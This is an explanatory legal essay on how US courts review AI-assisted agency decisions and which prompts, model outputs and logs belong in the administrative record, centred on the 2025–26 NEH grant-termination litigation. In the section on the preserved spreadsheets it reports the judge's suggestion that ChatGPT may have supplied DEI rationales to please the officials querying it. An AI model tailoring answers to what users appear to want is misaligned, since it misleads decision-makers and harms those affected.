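# What records make AI-assisted government decisions reviewable by courts

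## What do courts look at when they review a government decision?

In judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted within the law. In the United States, most such suits against federal agencies rest on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute that sets general procedures for agencies and lets people they have wronged sue. The agency may have refused a licence, cancelled a grant or repealed a safety rule. In each case the judge reviews the agency's decision rather than making it afresh. She reads the material the agency had and the reasons it gave, and asks whether a rational official, acting within the law, could have reasoned that way from that material.

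When officials use an artificial intelligence (AI) system to sort cases, summarise evidence or draft reasons, some of the material behind their decisions consists of instructions typed into a program, the program's answers and automatic logs, which agencies may not keep. The rules for deciding whether missing material matters are much older than the technology. The Supreme Court developed them in disputes about a highway, a small-town bank, a utility company, seatbelts and immigration.

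Courts must first decide, without deferring to the agency, whether a statute gave it the power it used. Bolinder (2026) warns judges against skipping this step. Courts then ask whether the agency used that power rationally, and on this question they are more deferential. A judge can therefore uphold a decision she thinks unwise, or reject one she might well have made herself because the agency explained it badly.

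### The material a court may consult

Section 706 of the APA, as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), lists the grounds on which a court must set agency action aside. They include exceeding statutory authority, violating the Constitution and skipping a required procedure. The most relevant ground here is that the action is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The court must review "the whole record or those parts of it cited by a party".

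As Alter (2020) explains in *A Record of What*, the APA defines "the whole record" only for formal proceedings, which resemble a trial. The vast majority of agency decisions are informal, ranging from ordinary case decisions to rules on which the public may comment. The agency gathers the documents itself and submits them to the court.

The Supreme Court's *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) supplied the working rule that courts review a decision on the "full administrative record", meaning everything the decision-maker had in front of him when he decided. The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a six-lane interstate through a 342-acre park in Memphis. Two statutes allowed this only if no "feasible and prudent" alternative route existed, and he never stated why he thought none did. When residents and conservation groups sued, the government produced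 affidavits, written for the lawsuit, to show that the Secretary had made the decision and that the facts supported it. The lower courts accepted the affidavits. The Supreme Court rejected them because they were "post hoc" rationalisations, meaning justifications supplied after the decision, and were not the record that the agency had compiled. It sent the case back for review on the full record.

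The Court also foresaw that the file alone might not show what the Secretary had considered. If so, the trial judge could call the officials to testify, although courts usually avoid inquiring into a decision-maker's thinking. Where the agency made findings at the time, a challenger would need "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before the officials could be questioned. An agency that writes down its findings when it acts therefore protects its officials from having to testify.

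Two years later, in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Supreme Court considered a decision with a complete file but a thin explanation. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, had refused an application to open one in Hartsville, South Carolina. After reconsidering, he wrote that he was "unable to reach a favorable conclusion as to the need factor" and listed the deposits of the institutions already in the area. An appeals court found this too unclear to review and ordered a trial with new evidence from both sides. The Supreme Court reversed that order. It said that review should focus on "the administrative record already in existence", not on a new record made in the trial court, and that a court that finds the reasons too thin should get more explanation from the agency. The Comptroller's letter was curt but gave the deciding reason, so the courts had to judge his refusal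 on that reason.

Under the resulting principle, which lawyers call the record rule, a court reviews agency action on the administrative record and not on evidence made for the lawsuit. Currey (2024), in *Rationalizing the Administrative Record for Equitable Constitutional Claims*, describes the rule as a strong presumption that courts should consider only the documents the agency submits. It sharply limits discovery, the stage at which each side can normally demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. Currey argues that the rule grew out of ordinary ideas about which evidence is relevant and that section 706 does not require it. If so, courts have more freedom to look beyond the record when a claim depends on something it would never contain, such as an official's hidden motive. Courts already recognise some exceptions. Ordinarily, though, a challenger sees only what the agency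 chose to hand over, so a person whose application was refused with the help of an AI system may never learn that the agency used one.

How much the agency must hand over is disputed. Under the narrow view, which Alter calls traditional, the record contains what the final decision-maker directly considered and leaves out most internal papers. Some trial courts also include whatever the staff involved in the decision considered, including emails and draft reports. This broader record can be much larger. When the government defended its decision to end an immigration programme in 2017, it offered a 256-page record consisting of fourteen documents that were already public.

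### The reasons a court may accept

Besides a complete file, a court needs to know which reasons the agency acted on, because the same documents can support several decisions, and for several reasons.

That requirement goes back to the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Commission was considering plans to reorganise a utility holding company, the company's managers bought some of its preferred shares. The Commission found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers convert those shares into stock of the new company as other holders could, and made them give the shares up at cost plus 4 per cent interest. The Commission said that earlier court decisions on the duties of trustees required this. The Supreme Court read those decisions and found that they did not. The Commission then argued that its long experience with reorganisations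 justified the order anyway. That experience may have justified it, but the Court measured the Commission's action "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done", and the Commission had not relied on its experience when it made the order.

The principle applies only to agencies. Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (2007) that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeals court may affirm a judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reason. The Supreme Court explained in 1943 that agencies differ because Congress had given the policy judgment to the Commission, and a court that supplied its own reasons would be making that judgment itself.

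The Commission reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time basing it on its experience and the purposes of the statute. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. It added that an agency must state its grounds clearly enough for a judge to understand them, since a court should not be "compelled to guess at the theory underlying the agency's action". This corollary bears directly on machine-assisted decisions.

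Justice Black had predicted something like this in his 1943 dissent. He wrote that the majority could make the Commission use more words, but it was hard to see what more words would add. He was partly right, because the managers ended up no better off. But the Commission based its second order on a judgment it had made and could defend, instead of the misreading of the law behind its first order.

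Courts usually decide whether an agency's reasons are good enough by applying the test from the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the federal road-safety agency ordered carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which it estimated could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 it had learned that manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in roughly 99 per cent of new cars, and that most of these belts could easily be detached and left that way. The agency concluded that the benefits might be minimal and repealed the whole requirement.

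The Court held that the repeal was arbitrary. Doubts about seat belts did not justify giving up on airbags, and the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone: "Not one sentence of its rulemaking statement discusses the airbags-only option." The industry's lawyers offered reasons why an airbag rule might have been a bad idea, but the Court refused to weigh them because they were not the agency's reasons.

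Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, as the test is known, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It normally fails if it

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
- entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem,
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it, or
- reached a result too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of view.

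The test gives the agency considerable freedom. The Supreme Court let the road-safety agency judge how far surveys of existing drivers applied to the whole population, and said that courts will uphold a decision of "less than ideal clarity" if they can reasonably work out how the agency reached it.

### Why timing matters

The Supreme Court applied these principles together in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) let people who had come to the country unlawfully as children apply for a two-year reprieve from removal, with permission to work. About 700,000 people had used it. In September 2017 the acting head of the department, Elaine Duke, ended the programme solely on the ground that it was illegal. A trial court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department a chance to provide a better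 one. In June 2018 her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left Duke's decision in place and issued a memorandum defending it. She repeated that the programme was illegal, and added that it was at least legally doubtful and that there were several policy reasons to end it.

Everyone in the case agreed that the department was allowed to end DACA, but the Court set the decision aside and refused to consider Nielsen's new reasons. An agency whose first explanation falls short can either explain more fully the reasons it had at the time or make a new decision, which can rest on new reasons but must follow the procedure a new decision requires. Nielsen had chosen the first course, so the Court judged the decision on Duke's reasons. It found them inadequate because Duke had not considered keeping the reprieve from removal while dropping the work permits and other benefits, or how far people had built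 their lives around the programme.

Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule against late reasons limits what lawyers may argue in court but does not bind agency heads, and that requiring a new decision was an empty formality. Chief Justice Roberts answered for the majority that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". People affected by a decision can respond to its reasons only if they know them. Reasons given at the time are also less likely to have been chosen because they are convenient in litigation, and neither litigants nor courts have to "chase a moving target".

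Brandes (2026) gives a further reason in *Record Sufficiency*, a paper on what the record of a single decision must contain. Even if an account composed after the event is true, nothing in it lets a reader rule out that someone invented the reasons afterwards. Suppose the Secretary in the Memphis case really had studied a route north of the park and rejected it on good grounds. His affidavit would have been true, but an official who had never considered the northern route could have signed the same affidavit after a meeting with the government's lawyers. A memorandum dated before the approval would allow a reader to distinguish the two cases.

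### Three things called a record

Lawyers, archivists and software engineers use "record" to mean different things. The administrative record is the documents and materials that an agency's decision-makers directly or indirectly considered, and a US court reviews the decision on that record. A federal record is recorded information that US agencies must preserve under the Federal Records Act, whether or not anyone sues. A decision record is an account of one decision: what the agency decided, who decided it, under which rule, on what evidence and for what reasons. Brandes distinguishes the decision record from the administrative record, which he places closer to the evidence and logs behind a decision.

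An invented case shows how these records differ. An official has a 900-page technical file supporting a licence application. She asks an AI system for a summary, reads it, and writes a two-page refusal. If the refusal covers the points just listed, it is the decision record. The technical file belongs in the administrative record, and the summary and her request for it may belong there too, depending on how broadly a court reads the word "considered". Whether she must save the summary and the request at all is a separate question under the Federal Records Act, and it arises as soon as she finishes using the AI system, perhaps years before a lawsuit. An agency may issue a clear refusal but no longer have the material behind it because someone deleted it, or it may keep extensive logs that don't include its reasons for refusing the application.

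### Where AI enters a decision

A model is a program that turns an input into an output using patterns its developers derived from data, rather than rules a programmer wrote. Some models produce a score or a category. Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, produce text or other content. The prompt is the instruction and material given to a generative model. One part of it, the system prompt, stays in place from one use to the next. Whoever configures the tool writes the system prompt, and the caseworker who uses the tool may never see it.

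The model version is the exact release that produced an output. The product's name does not identify the version, because a supplier can replace the model without renaming the product. A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system received, did and returned.

AI can enter a decision at three points, and an ordinary paper file has a different hole at each.

**Finding or summarising material.** Suppose 40,000 people comment on a proposed rule and the responsible official reads a twelve-page digest that a model wrote. The paper file contains the comments and the digest and looks complete, but it does not show what the prompt asked for, which comments the model passed over, or whether anyone opened the originals. These gaps could decide the case under the *State Farm* test. If fifty commenters proposed a workable alternative and the digest omitted it, the agency had the alternative,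 but it is hard to argue that the official considered it.

**Scoring or sorting cases.** A model may rate tax returns for audit or rank benefit claims by suspected fraud. The file will contain the score, or perhaps only the result, such as the fact that a claimant was investigated. It will lack the input data, the model version, the cut-off that determined who was investigated, and the name of whoever set it. Without these records, a court cannot easily tell whether the score relied on a factor that Congress had prohibited. Testimony, which the Court allowed as a fallback in *Overton Park*, helps less here because an official can try to recall her own thinking but may never have known what determined the score.

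**Drafting or making the decision.** When the system drafts the decision, the file contains a signed letter with reasons, which may well be fuller than the letter the Comptroller sent to Hartsville. But the file doesn't show whether the official decided first and then asked for supporting text, read the draft and adopted its conclusion, or signed without reading it. If the system decides alone, there is no official whose reasoning a court could ask about, and the file would have to show which rules or instructions the system applied to the case.

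The suspicion behind this last gap predates AI-assisted decisions. The challengers in *Overton Park* complained that the Secretary had made no independent decision and had just relied on the judgment of the Memphis City Council. If a model took the council's place, a court would face the same complaint and need evidence of what the official did with the model's output before signing.

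## What happened when a court asked for the record behind ChatGPT-assisted grant terminations?

In early April 2025 the federal government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, worth over $100 million. NEH funds research, archives and public programmes in fields such as history and literature. Three scholarly associations, led by the American Council of Learned Societies, sued in the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court in Manhattan. The Authors Guild and seven people who had lost their grants filed a separate suit there. Judge Colleen McMahon heard the cases together.

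In September 2025 the government filed what it certified as the administrative record. The filing did not show that an official had run project descriptions through ChatGPT and copied the answers into the list of grants to cancel. That came out only after the judge ordered a wider search. When she ruled for the plaintiffs in May 2026, she had the prompt, the answers and the official's sworn testimony about both.

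### How officials chose the grants

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. In February he told agency heads to review their grants with staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit he had created in the Executive Office of the President.

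NEH's own staff first reviewed the grants awarded under President Biden and rated each one high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection with the forbidden subjects, according to *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon's judgment of 7 May 2026. The ratings did not themselves terminate any grants, but NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that the aim was to find candidates for termination.

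Justin Fox of DOGE had meanwhile started his own review. He searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "indigenous", "tribal", "melting pot" and "equality", which he called "Detection Codes", and listed the matches under "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later admitted that these labels were subjective. Neither he nor his team leader, Nate Cavanaugh, had worked in government or judged a humanities project before. The plaintiffs add, in the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), that Fox's list had no counterpart terms such as "white" or "heterosexual". The document gives only one side's account, but it cites testimony and exhibits for nearly every line.

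Fox and Cavanaugh met NEH's leaders on 12 March and received the staff ratings the next day. The staff had marked 1,162 grants "N/A", meaning they saw no link to DEI or the other subjects. Fox used ChatGPT to review these grants. He testified that he wanted to find more grants to put "on the road to termination".

For each grant, he gave ChatGPT the short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He continued, "Respond factually in less than 120 characters", and told it to begin with "Yes." or "No." and add a brief explanation. The plaintiffs also quote an instruction to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description", which the judge leaves out.

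Fox never defined DEI for ChatGPT, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He also did not give it the grant applications or the expert reviews of them. Cavanaugh testified that neither he nor Fox had read the applications. The wording of the prompt also made "Yes" an easy answer, because most work on history or culture relates "at all" to diversity in some sense, and 120 characters leave little room for counterarguments.

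Some of the answers were plainly wrong. One project used multispectral imaging to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, and ChatGPT classified it as DEI because the work would shed light on Jewish thought. Another was a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programmes. ChatGPT summarised the description, added "#DEI" and answered "Yes". It also answered "Yes" for a plan to digitise books with movable paper flaps, describing the plan as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

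Other answers are harder to call errors because nobody had defined DEI. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre on the grounds that the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox defended that answer under oath, saying the film concerned "a specific race". According to the American Council of Learned Societies, he understood any grant about a particular minority group to be DEI. To measure ChatGPT's accuracy, a reviewer would first have had to choose among Fox's definition, NEH's, and whatever definition ChatGPT had learned in training.

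Fox then merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings into one list, which marked 1,057 grants "Yes" in a column headed "Yes/No DEI?". Every grant the staff had rated low, medium or high became a "Yes", so the list no longer showed those distinctions. Each grant's "DEI Rationale" either noted that NEH had identified DEI involvement or repeated ChatGPT's explanation word for word. By the plaintiffs' count, Fox and Cavanaugh also reviewed roughly 400 other Biden-era grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. The two men presumed those grants wasteful unless they suited the new administration. Being flagged by ChatGPT was therefore one of several ways a grant could end up on the termination list.

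McDonald received the list without learning that ChatGPT had written its rationales. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that the projects his staff had marked "N/A" were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", and argued that a grant should continue wherever its rationale showed no DEI component. But he also told Fox that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding", the concession that mattered most later. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. At his deposition, McDonald said that he did not consider AI an appropriate way to pick grants for termination, and he agreed that several of the rationales did not support the DEI label.

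### The reasons the grantees received

DOGE sent most of the termination letters on 2 April. The version that McMahon reproduces told grantees that their grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities", that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and that NEH was redirecting its money to support the President's agenda. It cited an executive order of 19 February as directing NEH to drop every activity that no statute required, though McDonald acknowledged in his deposition that the order did not mention NEH. The letter said nothing about DEI.

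Benjamin Holtzman, a historian at Lehman College and one of the plaintiffs, had a $60,000 grant for a book on resistance to white supremacist groups. ChatGPT classified the book as DEI because it highlighted "diverse groups joining forces to challenge white supremacists". According to the plaintiffs, every grantee received substantially the same termination letter. To contest his, Holtzman would have had to prove that he had complied with the terms of his grant, though no one had investigated whether he had. The judge found that the cancellations were not based on findings that particular recipients had failed to comply.

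The signature on the letters was also misleading. Fox worked on the text with a DOGE lawyer, and DOGE staff typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom with McDonald's permission. Fox sent the letters from an account outside NEH's email system.

A court applying *Chenery* to the letters alone would have tested grounds that had played little part in choosing which grants to cancel.

### The first record: 27 documents

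The government initially produced 27 documents, all from NEH, according to the judge's May opinion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an online database of lawsuits, gives the number as 23 in its entry for *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The docket shows that the government added four documents on 16 December 2025, which may explain the difference.

Those documents included an email of 1 April in which McDonald referred to a "DEI Rationale" and conceded that the decision was Fox's. They also included a list of grants to organisations that DOGE and NEH had marked for cancellation, later filed as an exhibit under the title *NEH Grants* (2026). The list has columns for the project, the recipient, the money and whether to keep or terminate the grant, but none for a reason. A careful reader could work out from the documents that somebody had written rationales,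 but they did not identify the author as a chatbot or disclose the keyword search.

The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York set out the government's argument against wider discovery in *Defendants’ Responses and Objections to Plaintiffs’ First Set of Requests for Admissions* (2026). The government relied on the record rule, arguing that the plaintiffs were challenging agency action and had made no strong showing of bad faith or of missing material. It cited decisions in which courts had refused wider discovery even to plaintiffs with constitutional claims, including free-speech claims. It maintained that its record already reflected the "procedure, process, and criteria used in selecting each grant", and it repeatedly offered to meet the plaintiffs to discuss any gaps.

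The government's account of who made the decision supported this position. The government maintained throughout that McDonald terminated the grants "after receiving input from Nate Cavanaugh and Justin Fox". If McDonald was the decision-maker, NEH's files were the natural place to look for what he considered, and a spreadsheet on Fox's computer was background that McDonald never saw.

The judge had already rejected part of the argument in September. In a docket note quoted in Law & Crime's *'Not optional or negotiable'*, she wrote that the government was "NOT correct" to confine the case to the administrative record. She said discovery was appropriate because the case was primarily a First Amendment lawsuit. The government continued to object, and the federal shutdown that autumn caused further delay.

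### The December orders

On 18 December 2025 the judge granted the plaintiffs' motions to compel discovery. This time she also found the record inadequate under the APA itself. It contained "no contemporaneous explanation of how grants were selected for termination" and did not show who had applied any criteria or what information they had looked at. Without this information, she reasoned, she could not apply the *State Farm* test or tell a genuine reason from a post hoc one.

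The government certified that the record was complete, but the judge wrote that completeness is "not an inquiry that ends with mere record certification". The documents already produced, and sworn statements by McDonald, showed that DOGE had played an integral part in selecting the grants to terminate. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she therefore held that the record should include material generated or relied on by DOGE, the White House budget office and the General Services Administration (GSA), which formally employed Fox and Cavanaugh. The gaps she identified included the attachments to emails about the final approvals and a shared spreadsheet that officials at several agencies could edit.

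This reasoning was based on emails that referred to missing attachments and a file of 27 documents for some 1,400 cancellations. It did not depend on any suspicion that officials had used AI.

Four days later, the judge implemented the ruling in *Order* (McMahon, 2025), which required a good-faith search of the files of every executive agency with any role in the terminations and every individual who had contributed to them. The search had to cover emails and texts sent "using any messaging application whatsoever". The government had until 16 January to produce the results and until 30 January to make McDonald, Fox, Cavanaugh and Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, available for questioning under oath, with no extensions.

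The order does not mention prompts, chatbots or AI. It reached the ChatGPT material because Fox had kept it in a spreadsheet, the kind of file an ordinary search finds. If he had left the exchanges in a ChatGPT account and noted only "Yes" or "No", officials searching email and shared drives could have complied in good faith and still missed the conversations.

### The 96 withheld documents

On 16 January 2026, the government produced about 3,700 documents, which were the first to describe the keyword search and the use of ChatGPT. The government also listed roughly 400 items it had withheld or redacted as privileged. Negotiations reduced the dispute to 96 documents, and on 5 February the judge ordered the government to hand over all of them (McMahon 2026, *Opinion and Order*).

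Most of that order concerns attorney-client privilege. Thirty-six of the documents had no lawyer on them. The government argued that officials at different agencies shared a legal interest in cancelling the grants lawfully, but the judge said this theory would make almost all coordination between agencies secret. Many of the other documents involved two DOGE lawyers, and the government could not show that either had authority to act as counsel for NEH or GSA. One of these lawyers had himself asked whether anyone had shown NEH's general counsel a draft press release.

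The second half deals with sixteen documents that the government withheld under the deliberative-process privilege, which lets officials exchange opinions and drafts before a decision without fear of later publication. The judge rejected the privilege for two reasons. First, she wrote, quoting an appeals court, that it "does not enter the picture at all" when a lawsuit is about the government's purpose. The plaintiffs' claims depended on why officials had cancelled the grants, so the privilege could not cover evidence of their reasons. Second, she had read the documents privately and found that a number of them contained no deliberation. In one email chain, dated 22 April, NEH staff discussed how to process two applications that DOGE had accidentally left out of its sweep nearly three weeks earlier.

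Her first reason could matter for AI material in other cases. An agency could plausibly describe a prompt and its answer as part of its thinking before a decision, but under her reasoning that description would not help the agency where the plaintiff attacks its motive. The order is limited authority for this, because the judge never mentions ChatGPT in it, her examples are routine administrative emails, and she called it a "fact-specific application of settled privilege principles". She refused to reconsider it on 27 February.

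According to the same order, the government found one set of 6,298 documents by searching for "Fox", "Cavanaugh", "DOGE" and "USDS", the initials of the U.S. DOGE Service. The judge told the government to explain why it could not remove the duplicates.

### What the testimony added

Testimony provided some information that no document could have. The prompt showed that Fox had not defined DEI, but only Fox could confirm that he had no clear idea how ChatGPT understood the term. Only McDonald could testify that nobody had told him about ChatGPT. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked whether the two DOGE staffers had consulted the grant applications, Cavanaugh replied, "We did not."

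Testimony also showed that even a record written at the time can be misleading. On 31 March 2025, Fox emailed McDonald, "We're getting pressure from the top on this". A judge reading only the file would have concluded that the White House was driving the timetable. Cavanaugh testified that there was no such pressure and that Fox's claim was a tactic to speed McDonald up.

Wolfson and McDonald seem to have been more candid in a text exchange. Shortly after the terminations, Wolfson wrote to McDonald that DOGE had cut grants "having nothing to do with DEI". McDonald replied with a thumbs-up, and testified that he had meant to agree.

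The plaintiffs put videos of the depositions online. In March 2026 the judge ruled that they could repost the videos because the witnesses were public officials acting in their official roles, according to Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

### The judgment of May 2026

On 7 May 2026 the judge ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial because the facts that mattered were not in dispute. She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had defended the terminations as a lawful way to carry out the President's orders and reduce discretionary spending.

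The new evidence mattered to these three holdings in different degrees, and it changed the result on authority. Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to make grants, with the advice of a council of experts, and gave DOGE no role. In July 2025, before discovery, the judge thought the plaintiffs were unlikely to prove that DOGE had taken over the decision. By May 2026 she had the spreadsheets, Cavanaugh's testimony that he and Fox had both rejected McDonald's advice, and Wolfson's admission that McDonald's phrase "it's your decision" was "hard to reconcile" with the government's account.

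The judge already expected in July 2025 that the plaintiffs would win on free speech, when neither she nor they had any evidence about ChatGPT. She later held, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that the government had discriminated against grantees for views favourable to DEI and for their perceived connection with the Biden administration. Cavanaugh's list of "Biden Grants", which was made without AI, supported the finding about the Biden administration.

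The scholarly associations added their equal-protection claim after the January production, and it drew most directly on the search terms and the chatbot. The judge found that the government had used explicit classifications by race, sex, religion and other characteristics, with no rational connection to a legitimate purpose.

The judge's findings leave the government little room to argue that ChatGPT, and not any official, did the classifying. She often writes that ChatGPT "classified" a project, but she finds that DOGE personnel "exercised decisive control" and selected the grants using ChatGPT's rationales, along with keywords and Biden-era status. Fox wrote the question for ChatGPT, decided which grants to ask it about and transferred the answers to the list. He kept to those answers when McDonald objected, and he defended some of them under oath.

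The judge did not decide the APA claims, which are the ones courts review on the administrative record. The government had argued that the whole dispute was really about grant agreements and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, a separate court where the Tucker Act sends claims for money on a contract with the United States. The judge rejected that argument for the constitutional claims and the claim that DOGE lacked authority. But two emergency Supreme Court orders in 2025 had cast doubt on whether trial courts like hers could hear APA challenges to cancelled grants, and the Authors Guild plaintiffs conceded that those orders appeared to rule out their APA claims for the time being. She left those claims undecided because they would have won the plaintiffs nothing extra. She also noted that courts disagree about whether DOGE is an "agency" under the APA.

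The rulings about the record are therefore in the December and February orders, and the May opinion recounts them mainly as procedural history. The judge was harsher in May, writing that the later documents confirmed that the government had not searched in good faith and that "misrepresentations" about the completeness of the first record "had been made to the Court". She never decided whether canceling a grant based on a 120-character chatbot answer is arbitrary and capricious. Her December opinion is a trial court's discovery ruling, which other judges may find persuasive but need not follow.

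She ordered the government to rescind the terminations and permanently barred it from enforcing them or giving the money to anyone else. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026 (No. 26-1829). On 5 August, the judge ordered the government to hold back 2.5 per cent of the grant money in case the plaintiffs' lawyers are awarded fees. The appeal was pending in late August. If the appeals court accepts the Tucker Act argument, it could overturn the judgment without addressing the records.

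### What the spreadsheets preserved

The spreadsheets let the judge follow a grant through most of the process. The staff's sheet showed that NEH had rated it "N/A". Fox's ChatGPT sheet held the description, the prompt and the answer, and the combined list repeated that answer as the "DEI Rationale". By comparing the last two, she could see that DOGE had given McDonald the chatbot's words as the reason for cancelling a grant. The prompt may have been the most useful item, because a column of "Yes" and "No" answers alone would not have shown how little Fox had asked.

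The court papers that describe this material most closely do not give a model version or any settings. The American Council of Learned Societies cites the ChatGPT sheet cell by cell, and McMahon quotes from it at length, but both call the tool only "ChatGPT", a name that covers many models. Neither mentions a saved chat history or says whether Fox submitted the 1,162 descriptions in one continuing conversation or separately.

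The plaintiffs could win without those details because the prompt and the answers were enough to show what Fox was looking for. But the details do bear on a suggestion the judge made in passing. She wrote that it "would hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied those reasons to please them. That is possible if the requests were part of one conversation, or if ChatGPT carried information over from earlier conversations. If it handled each request without access to the earlier ones, the loose wording "relate at all" is the more likely explanation.

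ChatGPT's explanation for the plastics project is about 175 characters long, although Fox had asked for fewer than 120, and it opens with "This description", one of the two phrases he had told the program to avoid. The model may have failed to follow the instructions, or Fox may have used a different prompt for that row or edited the text afterwards. A log of the original exchange would show which of these happened.

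## Which AI materials belong in the administrative record, and what follows if they are missing?

Judge McMahon could order the government to look for Fox's spreadsheets partly because the grantees had constitutional claims. A person who challenges a permit denial or a new regulation only under the APA usually gets no discovery. To see a prompt or a model's answer, she has to persuade the court that it belongs in the administrative record.

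The usual test is whether agency decision-makers "directly or indirectly considered" the material. Hurwitz (2024) restated this test for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries*. Material can count as indirectly considered even if the final decision-maker never saw it, as long as subordinates relied on it (Gordon, 2023, *Expanding the Administrative Record in Administrative Procedure Act Litigation*). A director who signs a refusal on a caseworker's advice has therefore indirectly considered the evidence the caseworker relied on.

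### How the test applies to six kinds of AI material

Few courts have applied this test to AI, so the answers here mostly extend the way judges treat paper.

The easiest case is a score that an official saw when she made her decision, such as a fraud risk of 87 out of 100 shown on her screen when she refused a claim. That score belongs in the record even if she disagreed with it. It is less certain that the cut-off that sent her the claim belongs there, because she may never have known it. But if a colleague set the cut-off, the material that colleague relied on to set it may belong in the record under Gordon's point about subordinates.

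A prompt that sets selection criteria should be in the record if officials used the results, because it determines which facts about a case matter. Agencies can argue that a prompt is part of their private deliberations, so including it is more contested than including the score.

When an official reads an AI summary in place of the evidence, both belong in the administrative record, because she directly considered the summary and the agency had the evidence before it. Leaving out the summary would falsely suggest that she had read the evidence itself. The evidence is also needed to check what the model left out. Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, worry less about summaries than about rules or analysis that a model drafts, because an agency's experts can check a summary much as they would check a search result. That is fair when an expert uses the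 summary to find her way around the file, but she can't check the summary if she reads nothing else.

Whether discarded drafts belong in the record is disputed. Suppose an official asks a model for one letter granting a licence and another refusing it, reads both and signs the refusal. Because she considered the grant letter, it belongs in the record under the broader approach that Alter describes, but it usually stays out under the narrower one. If she never opened the grant letter, it stays out under either approach because nobody considered it.

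Whether an official's private research query belongs in the administrative record depends on what the official did with the answer. A forester might ask a chatbot on her own phone how root rot spreads, and then approve a logging project. The exchange belongs in the record if the answer informed her decision, because she then considered it, but not if she was only curious. It makes no difference whose phone she used. Her use of the answer is hard to prove, since she may be the only person who knows that she asked.

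An unread log normally stays out of the administrative record because nobody considered it. It may still be good evidence of what people did consider, for example if it shows that an official had a 900-page file open for four seconds. A challenger will usually need discovery to use a log this way.

The most direct ruling comes from Massachusetts, where the American Public Health Association and others sued the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for terminating research grants. In *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record*, issued on 12 June 2025, Young (2025) ruled on six requests for missing material. His entire ruling on one request was "AI Use: Allowed." He refused a request for metadata (data about a file, such as its author and creation time) but left the plaintiffs free to seek it in discovery on their other claims. He gave no reasons for either ruling, though both fit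 the distinction between material that people considered and data that nobody read.

The next day, in a certification attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Production* (2025), an NIH official described the order as covering "any records about the alleged use of AI in grant terminations" and said the defendants were still working to comply. The word "alleged" suggests that Judge Young treated records of AI use as part of the administrative record without first deciding whether anyone had used AI.

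### The rule that keeps deliberations out

Two federal appeals courts have adopted a rule that could exclude much of this material. In the first case, the environmental group Oceana challenged the government's method of counting bycatch, the fish that crews catch but neither sell nor keep. Oceana wanted the Fisheries Service to produce its internal documents, or at least to list them in a privilege log with the reason for withholding each one.

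The D.C. Circuit, which hears many of the suits against federal agencies, refused to require an agency to list the documents that record its deliberations before a decision. In *Oceana, Inc. v. Ross*, Wilkins (2019) wrote that these documents are "immaterial" in arbitrary-and-capricious review unless the challenger shows bad faith or improper behaviour, so they are not part of the record. The agency instead certifies that the record is complete, and the court takes the certificate as a formal assurance that the agency evaluated the documents before leaving them out.

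*Blue Mountains* concerned a Forest Service plan to remove diseased trees around Walton Lake, a recreation site in Oregon. Hurwitz followed the D.C. Circuit because courts presume that an agency has assembled its record properly and because they judge a decision on the reasons the agency gave. Papers that merely helped the agency reach those reasons are therefore ordinarily irrelevant.

The second reason is stronger because it follows from *Chenery*, which bars an agency from defending its decision with reasons it never gave. By the same logic, a challenger arguably shouldn't be able to attack the decision with worse reasons found in the drafts. On this view, a decision is lawful if the official wrote sound reasons that the evidence supports, even if she had read a poor AI summary. But *State Farm* also requires the agency to have considered the important aspects of the problem. If an official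 mistakenly writes that she considered every comment, the summary may be the only document that shows she didn't.

The Ninth Circuit softened its opinion in April 2024. Hurwitz added that the privilege does not cover factual information on which the agency relied. He also clarified that judges may decide whether a document is deliberative and may order a privilege log to help them do so. Bad faith, the only justification for a log mentioned in the original opinion, is now one example of when a log might be justified.

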